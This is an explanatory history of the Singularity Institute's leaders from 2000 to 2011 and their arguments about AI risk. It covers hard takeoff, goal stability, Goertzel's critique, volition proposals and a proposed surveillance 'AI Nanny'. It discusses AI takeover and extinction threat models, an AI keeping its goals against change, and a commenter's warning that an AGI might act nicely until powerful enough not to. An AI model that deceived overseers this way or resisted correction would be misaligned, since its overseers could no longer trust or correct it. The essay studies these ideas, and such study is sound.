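# The Singularity Institute's Leaders in the 2000s and Their Views on AI Risk

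## Who ran the Singularity Institute from 2000 to 2010

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American non-profit and the first organisation devoted to making smarter-than-human artificial intelligence safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then twenty, founded it on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013. Most of its doctrine came from Yudkowsky, but other people managed it from 2004. Tyler Emerson was executive director until early 2009, followed by Michael Vassar as president until late 2011. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had his own company, held the title of director of research from 2007 until about 2010, and in October 2010 he published an essay against the institute's central claim.

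The institute used "singularity" to mean the creation, by any technology, of intelligence greater than human. Four other terms recur in its writings. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can reason and learn across the full range of tasks that humans can, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Friendly AI was the institute's name for an AI designed from the start to have goals that are good for humans and to keep those goals as it improves itself. A hard takeoff is a rapid rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence, driven by an AI improving itself. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited exchange between Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the programmer and donor Jaan Tallinn, defines it as a takeoff "that doesn't give humans time to react". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of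 humanity's potential. The institute worried that an AGI that went through a hard takeoff without Friendly goals could cause human extinction.

At first the founders planned to build an AI themselves. They told the tax authorities that their purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology from Timelines. They began taking donations in April 2001, launched a programming language named Flare that July, and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list of sympathisers that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and someone to run it.

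### Emerson, 2004 to 2009

The institute announced Emerson, whose field was non-profit management and fundraising, as executive director on 4 March 2004. The institute was very small. In its first bulletin that May, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, Emerson (2004) thanked nine donors for gifts over the previous two months. One had given $7,000, and five gave between $10 and $150 a month. His main appeal was for larger donors to pledge a total of $10,000 to match small gifts dollar for dollar over 90 days. One supporter had pledged $2,000 so far. All of the money would go towards "a subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky so that he could continue working on the theory of Friendly AI, which the institute wanted in place before it built anything.

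The same bulletin named a second officer, Michael Anissimov, whom the institute had made advocacy director on 7 April 2004 after he had volunteered for two years. His job was to speak for the institute at conferences and write for the public. He and Emerson also planned a website, 3 Laws Unsafe, to reach the audience of the film *I, Robot* that summer and persuade them that Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would not make a machine moral.

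In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where more funding was available. PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, and the appeal reached the full amount. He joined the board of advisors before the appeal closed. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post by an approving outsider on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, credited Emerson's arrival with turning a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group.

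The accounts partly support this. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's reading of the tax filings for 2002 to 2009, found that the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005 and by salary from 2006, the year large donors appeared. In 2007 three men, including Thiel, gave a total of $323,000. By January 2008 the institute had $568,842 in hand and a budget of about $391,000, of which $188,000 was for research. Its new directors were Bruce Klein for outreach, Jonas Lamis for partnerships and David Hart for open-source projects, with Susan Fonseca-Klein as chief administrative officer. The institute still depended on a few rich supporters, but on a larger scale.

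### Vassar, 2009 to 2011

Emerson left early in 2009. On 16 February Vassar introduced himself to supporters as president in a letter, MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), and told volunteers and donors to write to him from then on. He had an MBA, had just left an online music-licensing firm, and had helped arrange the matching funds for the institute's 2007 appeal. He promised more published research, grants to outside scholars, a survey of expert opinion on when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be, and a tool to expose inconsistencies in people's forecasts. The tool appeared later that year as a website, The Uncertain Future.

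In November 2009, during his first year, an intern named Amy Willey discovered that someone had been stealing from the institute. The loss came to $118,803, more than a quarter of what donors gave that year. The institute made Willey chief compliance officer in December and chief operating officer the following April. Anissimov had become media director early in 2009. Timelines does not say whether he had left and returned or only changed posts.

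The fullest account of what Vassar achieved is a farewell tribute in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). His successor wrote it, and the organisation had just benefited from Vassar's work, so it is probably somewhat generous. It credits him with nearly doubling the budget between 2009 and 2011, attracting the attention of academics such as the philosopher David Chalmers, and above all turning internet discussion into "a street-level movement". He had started a community in New York in 2006 and 2007, before he held any office. As president, he set up a Visiting Fellows programme with the researchers Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, which built a similar community in the Bay Area and supplied the institute with staff. ProPublica's digest of tax filings, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, confirms at least the growth in spending, with expenses rising from $644,669 in 2010 to $955,744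 in 2011.

It is less clear whether the institute knew what to do with more money. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), its representatives said their only immediate plan for further funding was a "Persistent Problems Group" that Vassar wanted to start. This was to be a panel of experts who would make sense of the literature on muddled popular subjects such as diet, a project not closely related to Friendly AI.

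Sources disagree about when Vassar's term ended. His biography on the website Edge, *Michael Vassar*, lists him as president until January 2012. The institute's own December 2011 update, Singularity Institute (2011), is better evidence. It reports that Vassar had "moved on" since that October to help found a medical company, and that Luke Muehlhauser was now executive director. Timelines dates Muehlhauser's appointment to November. Vassar's presidency therefore ended in late 2011, though he kept a seat on the board, and ProPublica still lists him as an unpaid director in 2014.

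### What "director of research" meant

Goertzel had a smaller role in the Institute's research than one biography suggests. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that he "never actually directed any research there apart from OpenCog", and that other people had always directed the rest. *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a biography on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, another group concerned with existential risk, describes him as responsible for "overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division".

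OpenCog was an open-source project to build an AGI. The institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, launched it in 2008 with a grant from the institute and a large amount of code and designs that Novamente had developed since 2001. Google's summer programme for student programmers paid for eleven interns that year. When Vassar took over from Emerson, the institute became less interested in OpenCog and decided that it was outside its focus. Goertzel kept the title for a while, then gave it up because he was no longer directing any of the institute's research. He stayed on as an adviser. He recalled that there had been talk of working in a more unified way, but this never happened, and he thought all this was quite ordinary for a small start-up.

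In a later online discussion, Yudkowsky objected to a description of Goertzel as a former researcher at the institute. He wrote that Goertzel had never drawn a salary from it and had long opposed its ideas, and that the only connection was that Emerson had once thought a project of his worth funding. When a reader replied that the title of director of research was bound to confuse people, Yudkowsky said he was willing to call it "a mistake on Tyler Emerson's part". Elsewhere he treated the appointment as an experiment in looking respectable. By his account, critics had complained that the institute wrote no code and that he had no academic credentials, so it took on OpenCog and appointed a professor, and "nothing much" changed.

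The two accounts hardly conflict on the facts. In both, Goertzel ran one project, which the institute paid for because Emerson wanted it to. They differ over how much Goertzel's title should count. The institute's own publicity is awkward for Yudkowsky on this point, because it presented Goertzel under that title for more than two years.

Sources also disagree about when Goertzel became director of research. He ties the title to the period when the institute was helping to fund OpenCog, and other summaries accordingly give 2008. But a news release from August 2007, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007), already lists him as "director of research at SIAI", so he held the title before the OpenCog project. *SIAI* records him speaking as director of research in October 2009, eight months into Vassar's presidency, and Timelines puts his resignation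 in 2010.

When Goertzel wrote his 2010 essay, he had worked beside the institute's researchers and knew their arguments well. But he had never been persuaded by them, so the essay doesn't mark a change of mind.

### The Singularity Summits

Far more people learned of the institute through its annual conference than through its research. The release for the third conference, *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* (2008), names the conference's founders as Emerson, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books had popularized the word "singularity". Some later accounts list Yudkowsky instead of Emerson, but the release dates from the period, and Emerson claimed to have created the event.

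| Year | Date and place | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May, Stanford University | Kurzweil; the philosopher Nick Bostrom; the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter; the environmental writer Bill McKibben |
| 2007 | 8–9 September, Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | The roboticist Rodney Brooks; Peter Norvig, Google's director of research; Goertzel; Yudkowsky |
| 2008 | 25 October, San Jose | Justin Rattner of Intel; the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal; the science journalist John Horgan; the novelist Vernor Vinge |
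| 2009 | 3–4 October, 92nd Street Y, New York | Chalmers; the physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram; the economist Robin Hanson; Vassar |
| 2010 | 14–15 August, San Francisco | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, later of DeepMind; the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski; the professional sceptic James Randi |

Emerson wanted the Summit to draw a large audience. A ticket cost $50 in 2007, and he told supporters that such an event would normally cost hundreds. (*SIAI* describes the Summit as free until 2008, but Emerson's own release contradicts this.) By 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498, and more than 800 people came, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009). The organisers also changed. Modha, who spoke at the 2008 Summit, thanked Emerson, Lamis and the Kleins in *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008* (2009), and Willey ran the Summits from 2010 to 2012. The 2010 invitation, which the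 Lifeboat Foundation carried, told buyers that almost all of the ticket price supported the institute's research and academic work. This overstated the contribution, since 2010 was the first year in which the Summit took in more than it cost.

Many of the speakers did not share the institute's views, and Goertzel, himself a speaker, praised it for inviting people who disagreed with it so strongly. Emerson's reasoning in 2007 helps explain this policy. He thought that the next few years offered a temporary chance to influence how advanced AI turned out, and that "only a small group of scientists" knew the central issues. The first task was therefore to get well-known people discussing the subject at all, which a conference of the already persuaded would not have done. Hofstadter contributed to this in 2006. He conceded that the singularity idea "seems wild" but said that it would still be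 "hugely irresponsible" for scientists not to look into it.

This breadth made the program less focused. The institute's press release for the 2009 event in New York, Singularity Institute (2009), listed a talk on the mathematics of beauty and creativity, and a speaker best known for political forecasting. A reviewer for The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, complained that many speakers had given talks they had already given elsewhere, with a few words about the singularity added at the beginning and end. He thought a few talks were very good, including Michael Nielsen's on quantum computing.

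In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and deserved serious discussion. He planned to attend the Summit and encouraged others to go, but he did not consider its host, the institute, a strong opportunity for donors. His knowledge of the field then came from two blogs and from conversation with Vassar. Under the post, he explained that he doubted the charity because he could find no basis for putting its chance of success above any particular number, however small.

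Tallinn was warmer about the Summit. In May 2011 he told Karnofsky that it was valuable as a place to discuss and spread these ideas, but that the institute's most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. When asked, he said he would rather see the institute develop tools to make AGI safer than raise awareness. He was not a neutral judge, since he had put up matching money for the institute's appeal the previous winter, yet even he valued the conference mainly as a means of promoting the institute's ideas.

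The institute came to hold much the same view. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had founded. Joshua Fox, an associate of the institute, said the event had been "always off-topic" for it. The institute's tax filings list asset sales of $332,324 for 2012 and $365,806 for 2013, after none in the previous two years, and the Summit probably accounts for most of that. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), most of the proceeds were to go into a separate fund for a team of Friendly AI researchers.

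## Emerson and Vassar: design safety in before building

The institute had wanted such a team since at least 2004, when it planned to build the world's first AGI itself. An unsigned update in that May's bulletin, Emerson's *The SIAI Voice* (2004), described the planned "seed AI", a program that would start at a modest level and improve itself. The institute thought its design for the program's intelligence was nearly complete, but the theory for keeping the program Friendly still needed a great deal of work. The development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky.

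The theory had to come first because the institute's own policy was not to start a project "with a major potential for existential risk" without proof that the net result would be good for all of humanity.

In the same bulletin, the institute argued for building AI because it would probably arrive before brain implants or other routes to greater intelligence, and because a small organisation could do more to influence it. The institute wanted to speed AI up as well as make it safe. In later writings it added that a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce, because the benefits and the competitive advantage would be so large. In its view, if someone was going to build AGI anyway, it was better for careful people to do so first, having already settled what the AGI's goals should be.

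The policy had two weaknesses. It bound only the institute, so a less careful group could finish while the institute was still working on its proof. It also left the standard of proof vague. Elsewhere in the bulletin, the theory of Friendly AI only had to be "sufficiently complete" before work could responsibly begin, which is much less than proof. And in 2008 the institute helped fund OpenCog, which had no such proof. Either the institute did not think OpenCog could become dangerous, or it was no longer applying the policy strictly.

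### The campaign against Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's three laws, invented for his stories in the 1940s, are an attempt to make robots safe with rules. A robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. On 15 July 2004, the day before the film *I, Robot* opened, the institute launched the website 3 Laws Unsafe, with articles by several authors, a blog, weekly polls and a reading list. It presented the campaign as a continuation of Asimov's work, since he had often written about how the laws fail.

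The blog post *Asimov Laws* (2004) preserves a fuller version of the case against Asimov's laws, taken from Accelerating Future, the website of the institute's advocacy director, Anissimov. Part of the objection is that the laws are much too simple. A word like "harm" seems basic to people only because they already understand so much, and a programmer would have to supply all of that understanding. The laws are also adversarial, in that they treat making an AI friendly like forcing a hostile person to behave, when the designers could have given it different motives in the first place.

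Emerson (2004) gave a short version of this in the launch announcement, *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*. He called the constraints in the film "extremely dangerous" and said that the institute was working on "a mind that is humane in nature". Yudkowsky had explained in the May bulletin what this might mean. He said that people can recognise Gandhi or Martin Luther King as morally better than themselves, and he thought a Friendly AI could reach or surpass that level.

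The complaint about simplicity also applies to the institute's alternative, because "humane" is no easier to define for a machine than "harm". The complaint about adversarial rules has lasted, and Louie Helm of MIRI repeated it years later in an article for Gizmodo. He also dismissed deontology, the family of rule-based ethical theories, as a broken foundation that nobody took seriously. He overstated this, since many moral philosophers defend it. In the same article, Goertzel agreed that Asimov's laws were designed "to fail in interesting ways", so he and the institute did not disagree about them.

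The campaign probably did little to change public opinion. *Beyond Asimov*, a 2009 article on robotics, mentions it as an attempt to counter people's expectations of robots after the film, but adds that the media still often discussed robots in terms of the three laws.

### Emerson's own views, and the institute's stated mission

Emerson's other notable statement on the subject, in the 2007 Summit release, was that there was "a crucial window of opportunity" to influence the outcome. He did not say when the window would close, how likely a disaster was, or whether he expected a hard takeoff. Little else records his own views. Both statements come from press releases, one promoting a website and the other selling tickets, and the technical policy in the 2004 bulletin is better read as the institute's than as his. He clearly believed that the early choices would matter most, but it is impossible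 to tell how far he had examined the arguments himself.

The institute's tax forms show how its aims changed under Emerson and Vassar. The founders' wording, about creating a Friendly AI, stood until 2006. In 2007, according to Timelines, the aim became to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and to support a community of researchers working on AGI and on Friendly AI. The institute no longer expected to do everything itself. It appointed Goertzel that year, and the new wording also suited his interest in AGI generally.

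The form changed again in 2010, by which time the institute had lost interest in OpenCog. The institute now aimed to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, and it hoped for a research community that would work on *safe* AGI. It also added a broader purpose, to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

This looks like a small retreat from building an AI. In February 2011 the institute's staff told GiveWell that they were still laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI, which could eventually cost several million dollars a year. Their ultimate mission was to see that someone built a Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one, so they were wary of publishing anything that would help other people build AGI. Karnofsky, who was interviewing them, thought this was probably a mistake. He argued that a group with real insight into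 AGI should be able to produce something useful and harmless along the way, such as better speech recognition, which would give outsiders a reason to trust it.

### Vassar's path from nanotechnology to AI

Before he turned to AI, Vassar was interested in another technology that he thought could end the human race. He discovered molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to manufacture things atom by atom, at Penn State, where he began studying biochemistry at 16. He later worked in several biology laboratories and at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In an article on the commercial prospects of nanotechnology, which his Lifeboat Foundation biography quotes, he predicted cheap replacements for most durable goods. He also warned that the technology could affect the risk of terrorism, of wars that destroy everything, and of human extinction through competition with robots, intelligent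 or not. He and Robert Freitas wrote a proposal for a "nanoshield", which Cobb (2009) describes in *October 21, 2009 Episode* as an analysis of the risks of advanced molecular manufacturing.

Greater Kashmir's *Looking into the Future*, an excerpt from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), dates Vassar's change of focus to 2003. He had been considering whether to work on the dangers of nanotechnology when he met Yudkowsky, whose writing he had followed online for years, and he came to see AI as the nearer and greater threat. The Lifeboat biography describes a more gradual shift, in which he began to think about nanotechnology in light of theories about AGI. It was written no earlier than summer 2007 and still lists him as a member of a nanotechnology task force, so he did not simply drop one subject for the other.

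### The September 2009 interview

Vassar gave his clearest account of the institute's reasoning on the podcast The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe, in *SGU Episode 218* (2009), ten days before that year's Summit. His interviewer asked how anyone could stop a self-improving AI from deciding that humanity was irrelevant, and supposed that the institute's answer was something like Asimov's laws. Vassar said that it was definitely not, and that the institute had run a campaign against them, though he misremembered the campaign's name as "Three Laws Bad" and dated it to 2005.

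When the interviewer then explained that he meant constraints in general, Vassar rejected those too. "You never constrain a god," he said, and he called constraint in the most general sense "suicide". He did not explain why, but a remark he made to Forbes a few weeks later suggests a reason. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that humans after the singularity will be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world". A restraint that humans devise will hold only if the AI cannot find a way round it, and humans would be unable to check whether it could.

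His alternative was to choose what the AI wants. The designers of a machine specify everything about it, including its preferences, so they don't need to create something that wants to destroy them and then restrain it. He warned against picturing the AI as a child, because a child is born with its own instincts.

The interviewer asked what would stop an AI that starts out harmless from becoming malignant as it keeps rewriting itself. Vassar replied that for a single AI, a change of goal does not count as an improvement, and that such changes are "necessarily accidents or compromises". He said an AI that wants ice cream will never decide that it wants chocolate candy instead, however clever it becomes.

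The interviewer pointed out that the AI could still decide that human brains were the best thing to make ice cream from. Vassar agreed. Greater intelligence would change the AI's methods but not its goal, so the goal had to be right from the start. He said the institute's approach was to make the AI want to create "human value". People find it very hard to describe what they value, so the AI would very likely have to find out by looking at their brains. When asked if this meant it would value human life, he said no, it would value "whatever it is that humans value". Presumably he thought this would protect people well enough, since most of them value staying alive.

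This partly answers the complaint that nobody can define "humane", because the programmers need not write the definition themselves if the AI can learn it. But they would still have to tell the AI what to look for in a brain, and what to do when people want incompatible things or want something they would regret. Vassar did not discuss these problems, which are also hard to reconcile with his earlier assurance that the creators of an AI can designate all of its preferences "if you merely decide to do so".

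### Would an AI keep its goals?

The argument for stable goals is short enough to write down. Let *U* be the AI's present goal, expressed as a score for every possible future. The AI is considering whether to rewrite itself so that it pursues a different goal, *V*. It has to judge this plan by *U*, because *U* is the only goal it has. A successor that pursues *U* can be expected to do at least as well by that standard as an equally capable successor that pursues *V*:

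E[*U* | successor pursues *U*] ≥ E[*U* | successor pursues *V*]

So the AI has no reason to switch, and usually has a reason not to. This holds even if *U* is not a sensible goal, such as one about ice cream.

Vassar limited the argument to a single AI that involves no randomness and was not made from a human. These exceptions are important because they leave several ways for an AI's goals to change. In an economy of many AIs, one might compromise, in Vassar's sense, by agreeing to change its goals in a bargain with a stronger rival, since getting half of what it wants is better than getting nothing. In an ecosystem, the AIs that copy themselves most would become the most common, whatever the others wanted. If a program improves itself by trying random changes and keeping those that make it perform better, its goals can drift without its deciding to change them.

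A mind made from a human might have no single *U* to protect. In an undated post that Quotewise's *President of the Singularity Institute* reproduces, Vassar wrote that humans are so far from rational that "haphazard bootstrapping" would leave them "utterly transformed, and essentially recreated". He also thought a highly rational AGI would be "a massive existential threat" even if its ability were below human level.

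The institute had replies to some of this. If there is a hard takeoff, the first AI may leave its rivals so far behind that only one matters. Builders can also avoid random methods and copied human brains, which is a good reason to design an AI from scratch. But the claim is then only that an AI will keep its goals if its builders know how to design one that does. In 2009 they did not know how, so the interviewer's worry was better founded than Vassar allowed. Seventeen months after the interview, the institute's staff told GiveWell that one of their main research questions was how to build something that could keep modifying its own source code "while holding a constant overall goal". The inequality gives an AI a motive to preserve its goals, but to succeed the AI must also be able to foresee what each rewrite will do.

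The disagreement continued after Vassar's presidency. In the 2012 *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, his successor, Muehlhauser, could not see why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was "stupid" and replace it when the system had every reason to preserve that goal. Goertzel thought a superintelligence might well outgrow a foolish goal.

The argument for designing safety in first does not depend entirely on whether an AI's goals are stable. If they are, a mistake in the original design will be permanent. If they can change, even a good design may not stay good, and a proof of safety would have to cover every later version of the AI. Unstable goals therefore make caution more important, but they also make the proof the institute wanted much harder to obtain.

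### How much caution, and how certain a disaster

Vassar did not want AGI research to stop. He told Barrat that people should try to develop AGI "with all due care", by which he meant far more care than Ebola or plutonium requires. Barrat's book appeared in 2013 but describes him as the organisation's president, so they probably spoke while he still held that office.

Vassar's public statements left little room for outcomes between paradise and extinction. According to Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010*, he told people that they would either live forever or, along with everyone they loved, be "killed by robots". In September 2009, during his first year as president, he debated the singularity with a sceptical blogger. Weird Things (2009) published the exchange, which is largely about ticket prices and Ray Kurzweil's forecast for 2045. Vassar defended the forecast by estimating that the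 world would spend nearly a trillion dollars on relevant research by then. The blogger replied that most of that money would go to projects with other aims.

By 2015 Vassar was describing the danger in stronger terms. In Big Think's *Better-Than-Human AI Would Undoubtedly Eradicate Us, with Michael Vassar*, he said that if anyone invented a greater-than-human AGI "without due caution", human extinction would be "all but certain" and would follow very soon. He considered this conclusion "basically analytically compulsory" and thought AI was unusual among the great risks because it could be analyzed this way. He saw biotechnology and economic troubles as more immediate but far more complicated.

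Vassar's prediction that AGI would kill everyone applied only to AGI built without "due caution." But he gave no test for due caution that anyone could apply beforehand, so it is hard to say what would count against the claim. If a project turned out well, he could conclude that its builders had been careful enough. The claim also does not follow from logic alone. It depends on the goal-stability argument, whose exceptions he had listed himself, and on humans being unable to correct a powerful AI once it is running.

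He had also been less sure of the solution than of the danger. The Lifeboat biography, which dates from before his presidency, says that he worried about unfriendly AI and supported the institute's proposal, but was "concerned about the realism of this approach". It does not explain why. Someone can consistently believe that a problem is deadly and that the best available solution may not work, but a donor who heard only his Summit remarks would not have learned of his doubts about the solution.

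Vassar was still arguing the point in October 2025, in a conversation with the journalist Cade Metz. Davis, a writer who had known Vassar since 2008, recorded and published it. Vassar called the probability of disaster "essentially certainty", although he agreed that the AI he had in mind might still be a long way off. He also said that everybody's goal had always been to get people to take a few simple arguments seriously and to check whether anyone could make them rigorous. This may describe his own aims, but not those of the institute, which had set out to create the AI itself and still hoped to assemble a team to do so when he was president.

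## Goertzel: build early systems and learn from them

Goertzel agreed with Vassar that an AGI could wipe out humanity, but he thought nobody could find out how to make one safe without first building some simple ones. His fullest statement of this view grew out of an appeal for money that he posted on his blog on 10 October 2010. He estimated that about 33 people and $25 million over five years, or $10 million with cheaper staff abroad, would probably get him to an "AGI toddler", a program with roughly the mind of a small child. Anonymous commenters said they were glad he lacked the money, because an AGI had to be exactly right the first time or the future was lost. Goertzel (2010) replied under the post that this was "paranoid, irrational thinking" and asked for an argument. One of them sent him to Yudkowsky's post on the fragility of value. Goertzel answered that Yudkowsky's post only restated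 the claim and mentioned a long defence that Yudkowsky was too busy to summarise.

One commenter told Goertzel that going ahead without being completely sure an AGI was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust". Other readers emailed to ask exactly where he differed from the institute, and he published his answer on 29 October.

In this essay Goertzel said he supported most of the institute's activities and thought it useful to bring such questions to futurists' attention. He also accepted that AGI was an existential risk, as were nanotechnology and biotechnology. But he rejected the "Scary Idea", which he defined as the belief that progress towards advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He named Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil as people who knew the institute's thinking well and did not believe this either.

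### The four premises

Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together from what he had read and heard. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift into having little respect for them. Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans will have little hope of stopping it. Unless the takeoff starts from a provably Friendly design, it will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist. Goertzel thought the argument made sense given its premises, but he did not accept most of them.

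Goertzel found the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible" but was not convinced, because he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection to other beings. He had made a better objection under the earlier post but left it out of the essay. There he had pointed out that people would build an AGI as an outgrowth of human intelligence, intending it to be good for them, rather than pick a mind at random. This makes the claim much less relevant, though it doesn't settle how close good intentions would bring the builders to a safe design.

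Goertzel answered the argument that human values are fragile by saying that they had changed over time, already took many forms and were "fairly robust". In the earlier comments he had described them as a self-organising system that would grow something related in place of any part that disappeared. That may be true of human societies, where each generation starts with human instincts, but he gave no reason to expect the same of a partial copy of those values in a machine.

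Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate its probability. He considered it "very unlikely" until an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong view on whether a takeoff from an apparently friendly but unproven AGI would end badly. He thought the outcome would depend on features of the AGI that researchers would identify over years and decades of experimenting with early systems.

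Goertzel mostly raises doubts here rather than refuting the institute's argument. These doubts are enough to support his complaint that the institute had shown a disaster to be possible and then talked as if it were likely, but they do not show that a disaster is unlikely.

### Could anyone prove an AGI safe?

Goertzel also doubted that the institute's remedy would work. A proof about the real world always needs assumptions, and he wondered who would decide whether they were reasonable, perhaps most scientists or perhaps the institute itself.

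He then argued that a change in scientists' understanding of physics could make a proof about a program irrelevant, because the proof applies to an abstract computer, while a real computer obeys physical laws. He added that no proof could rule out aliens who were waiting to eat humanity once its IQ reached 333. The physics argument is the weakest part of his case, since new physics has rarely changed how ordinary machines behave. It has some force for a superintelligence, which might discover and use effects unknown to its designers.

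Defining the goal is a more serious difficulty. Even if someone proved that an AGI with a certain architecture would always pursue a goal *G*, they would still have to express "safety" or "friendliness" as *G* to make the AGI safe. Goertzel thought human values were too vague and changeable for that. People know them mostly through practice and empathy. He thought an AGI would learn them best by interacting with people in real life, a process whose results are hard to guarantee.

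He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would have to be partly unpredictable. He based this on neuroscience, his own practical designs, and his theoretical work on GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture.

GOLEM was Goertzel's attempt to design an AGI that could become far more intelligent without losing its original goals. Builders could wrap this outer framework around many different AGI systems, and it would use a powerful but specialised AI to estimate probabilities. The published paper, *GOLEM* (Goertzel 2014), offered "an informal but careful argument" that such a system might keep its goals through radical self-improvement. Goertzel had circulated the design by October 2010, when he called it a possible path to a provably safe AGI and closer to one than anything the institute had made public. But it would use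 far too much computing power to be practical. An informal argument also falls short of a proof, so his comparison mainly shows how little the institute had published.

### Whose wishes should an AGI follow?

Even an AI designed to keep its goals perfectly would need good ones. Yudkowsky (2004) described the institute's candidate in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that a Friendly AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on the wishes that converge.

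Yudkowsky gave the example of Fred, who decides to murder Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

In March 2010, Goertzel rewrote the story in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (Goertzel, 2010). In his version, Fred wants to marry Susie, partly because she unconsciously reminds him of his mother. By the same reasoning, an AI could decide that Fred did not really want to marry her. Goertzel said he would be very wary of any being that treated him like this. He also doubted that there was one future Fred to consult, because a man with inconsistent wishes could develop in many directions. He thought that part of being human was that people outgrow their mistakes for themselves.

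His alternative starts from what people want and believe now. He called a person's goals and beliefs together a "gobs", because what a goal means often depends on beliefs. If *n* people have the gobses *g*₁, …, *gₙ*, the AI looks for a single gobs *g* that is logically consistent, is compact, has good evidence for its beliefs, and has a high average similarity to everyone's own:

(1/*n*) × [sim(*g*, *g*₁) + … + sim(*g*, *gₙ*)]

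Goertzel left much of this open, including how to measure similarity, what kind of average to use and how to weigh the four criteria against each other. Different groups could choose different settings and get different goals, so the method would not end political arguments about what the AGI should do. He regarded this flexibility as an advantage and thought Yudkowsky's proposal would also turn out to be flexible if anyone made it precise. His own method was simple enough to try on small software agents straight away.

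Goertzel's one piece of experimental evidence came from a probabilistic reasoning program, which he had used to repair inconsistent sets of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time. Sometimes the result was very different from the original set, even when a consistent set lay close to it. He took this as a warning that extrapolating people's values step by step might produce values far from their original ones, though he admitted that repairing beliefs was not quite the same process.

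A commenter on *A Review of Proposals Toward Safe AI* objected that Goertzel's aggregated volition would preserve people's wishes to destroy other groups and would thereby destroy the world. An average would dilute a murderous wish held by few people, but a widely shared hatred could survive. Goertzel conceded that his method would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than Yudkowsky's would. He suggested sampling people's goals when they were in a reflective mood, which would leave out rage but not settled prejudice. In 2012 he revised the idea again because readers had confused aggregation with averaging. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, the new version would combine different values into a "conceptual blend".

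Goertzel never claimed that aggregated volition was provably safe. In the same post, he wrote that the main open question about beneficial AGI was whether an AGI's goals would stay stable as it changed itself and met new conditions. On that point he was much closer to the institute than the essay suggests.

### From artificial toddlers to an AGI Nanny

The essay proposed starting with early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' assistants, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study how these behaved, paying as much attention to their ethics as to their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide collectively what to do. It might go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race.

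The plan depends heavily on Goertzel's view of takeoffs. If an artificial toddler cannot suddenly become superhuman, its mistakes will be survivable and researchers can learn from them; otherwise, they may not get a second try. Good behaviour in an early system also might not carry over to a later one, because, as a commenter had warned Goertzel, an AGI might act nicely until it was powerful enough to do otherwise.

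Goertzel was "a lot more worried" about malicious people using early AGIs for mass destruction. He had seemed less concerned under three weeks earlier, when he told a commenter that people who are good with technology seldom want to cause mass destruction. By the following year he was imagining a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists teaming up with terrorists.

That danger was his main reason for the Nanny. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, argued that nobody could halt technology, that it let ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that people would become less and less able to monitor it. A permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable even if it were possible. He therefore proposed an AGI perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its programmers would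 give it these instructions, among others:

- Do not change your original goals or rapidly increase your own intelligence.
- Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.
- Prevent the development of technology that would threaten this work.
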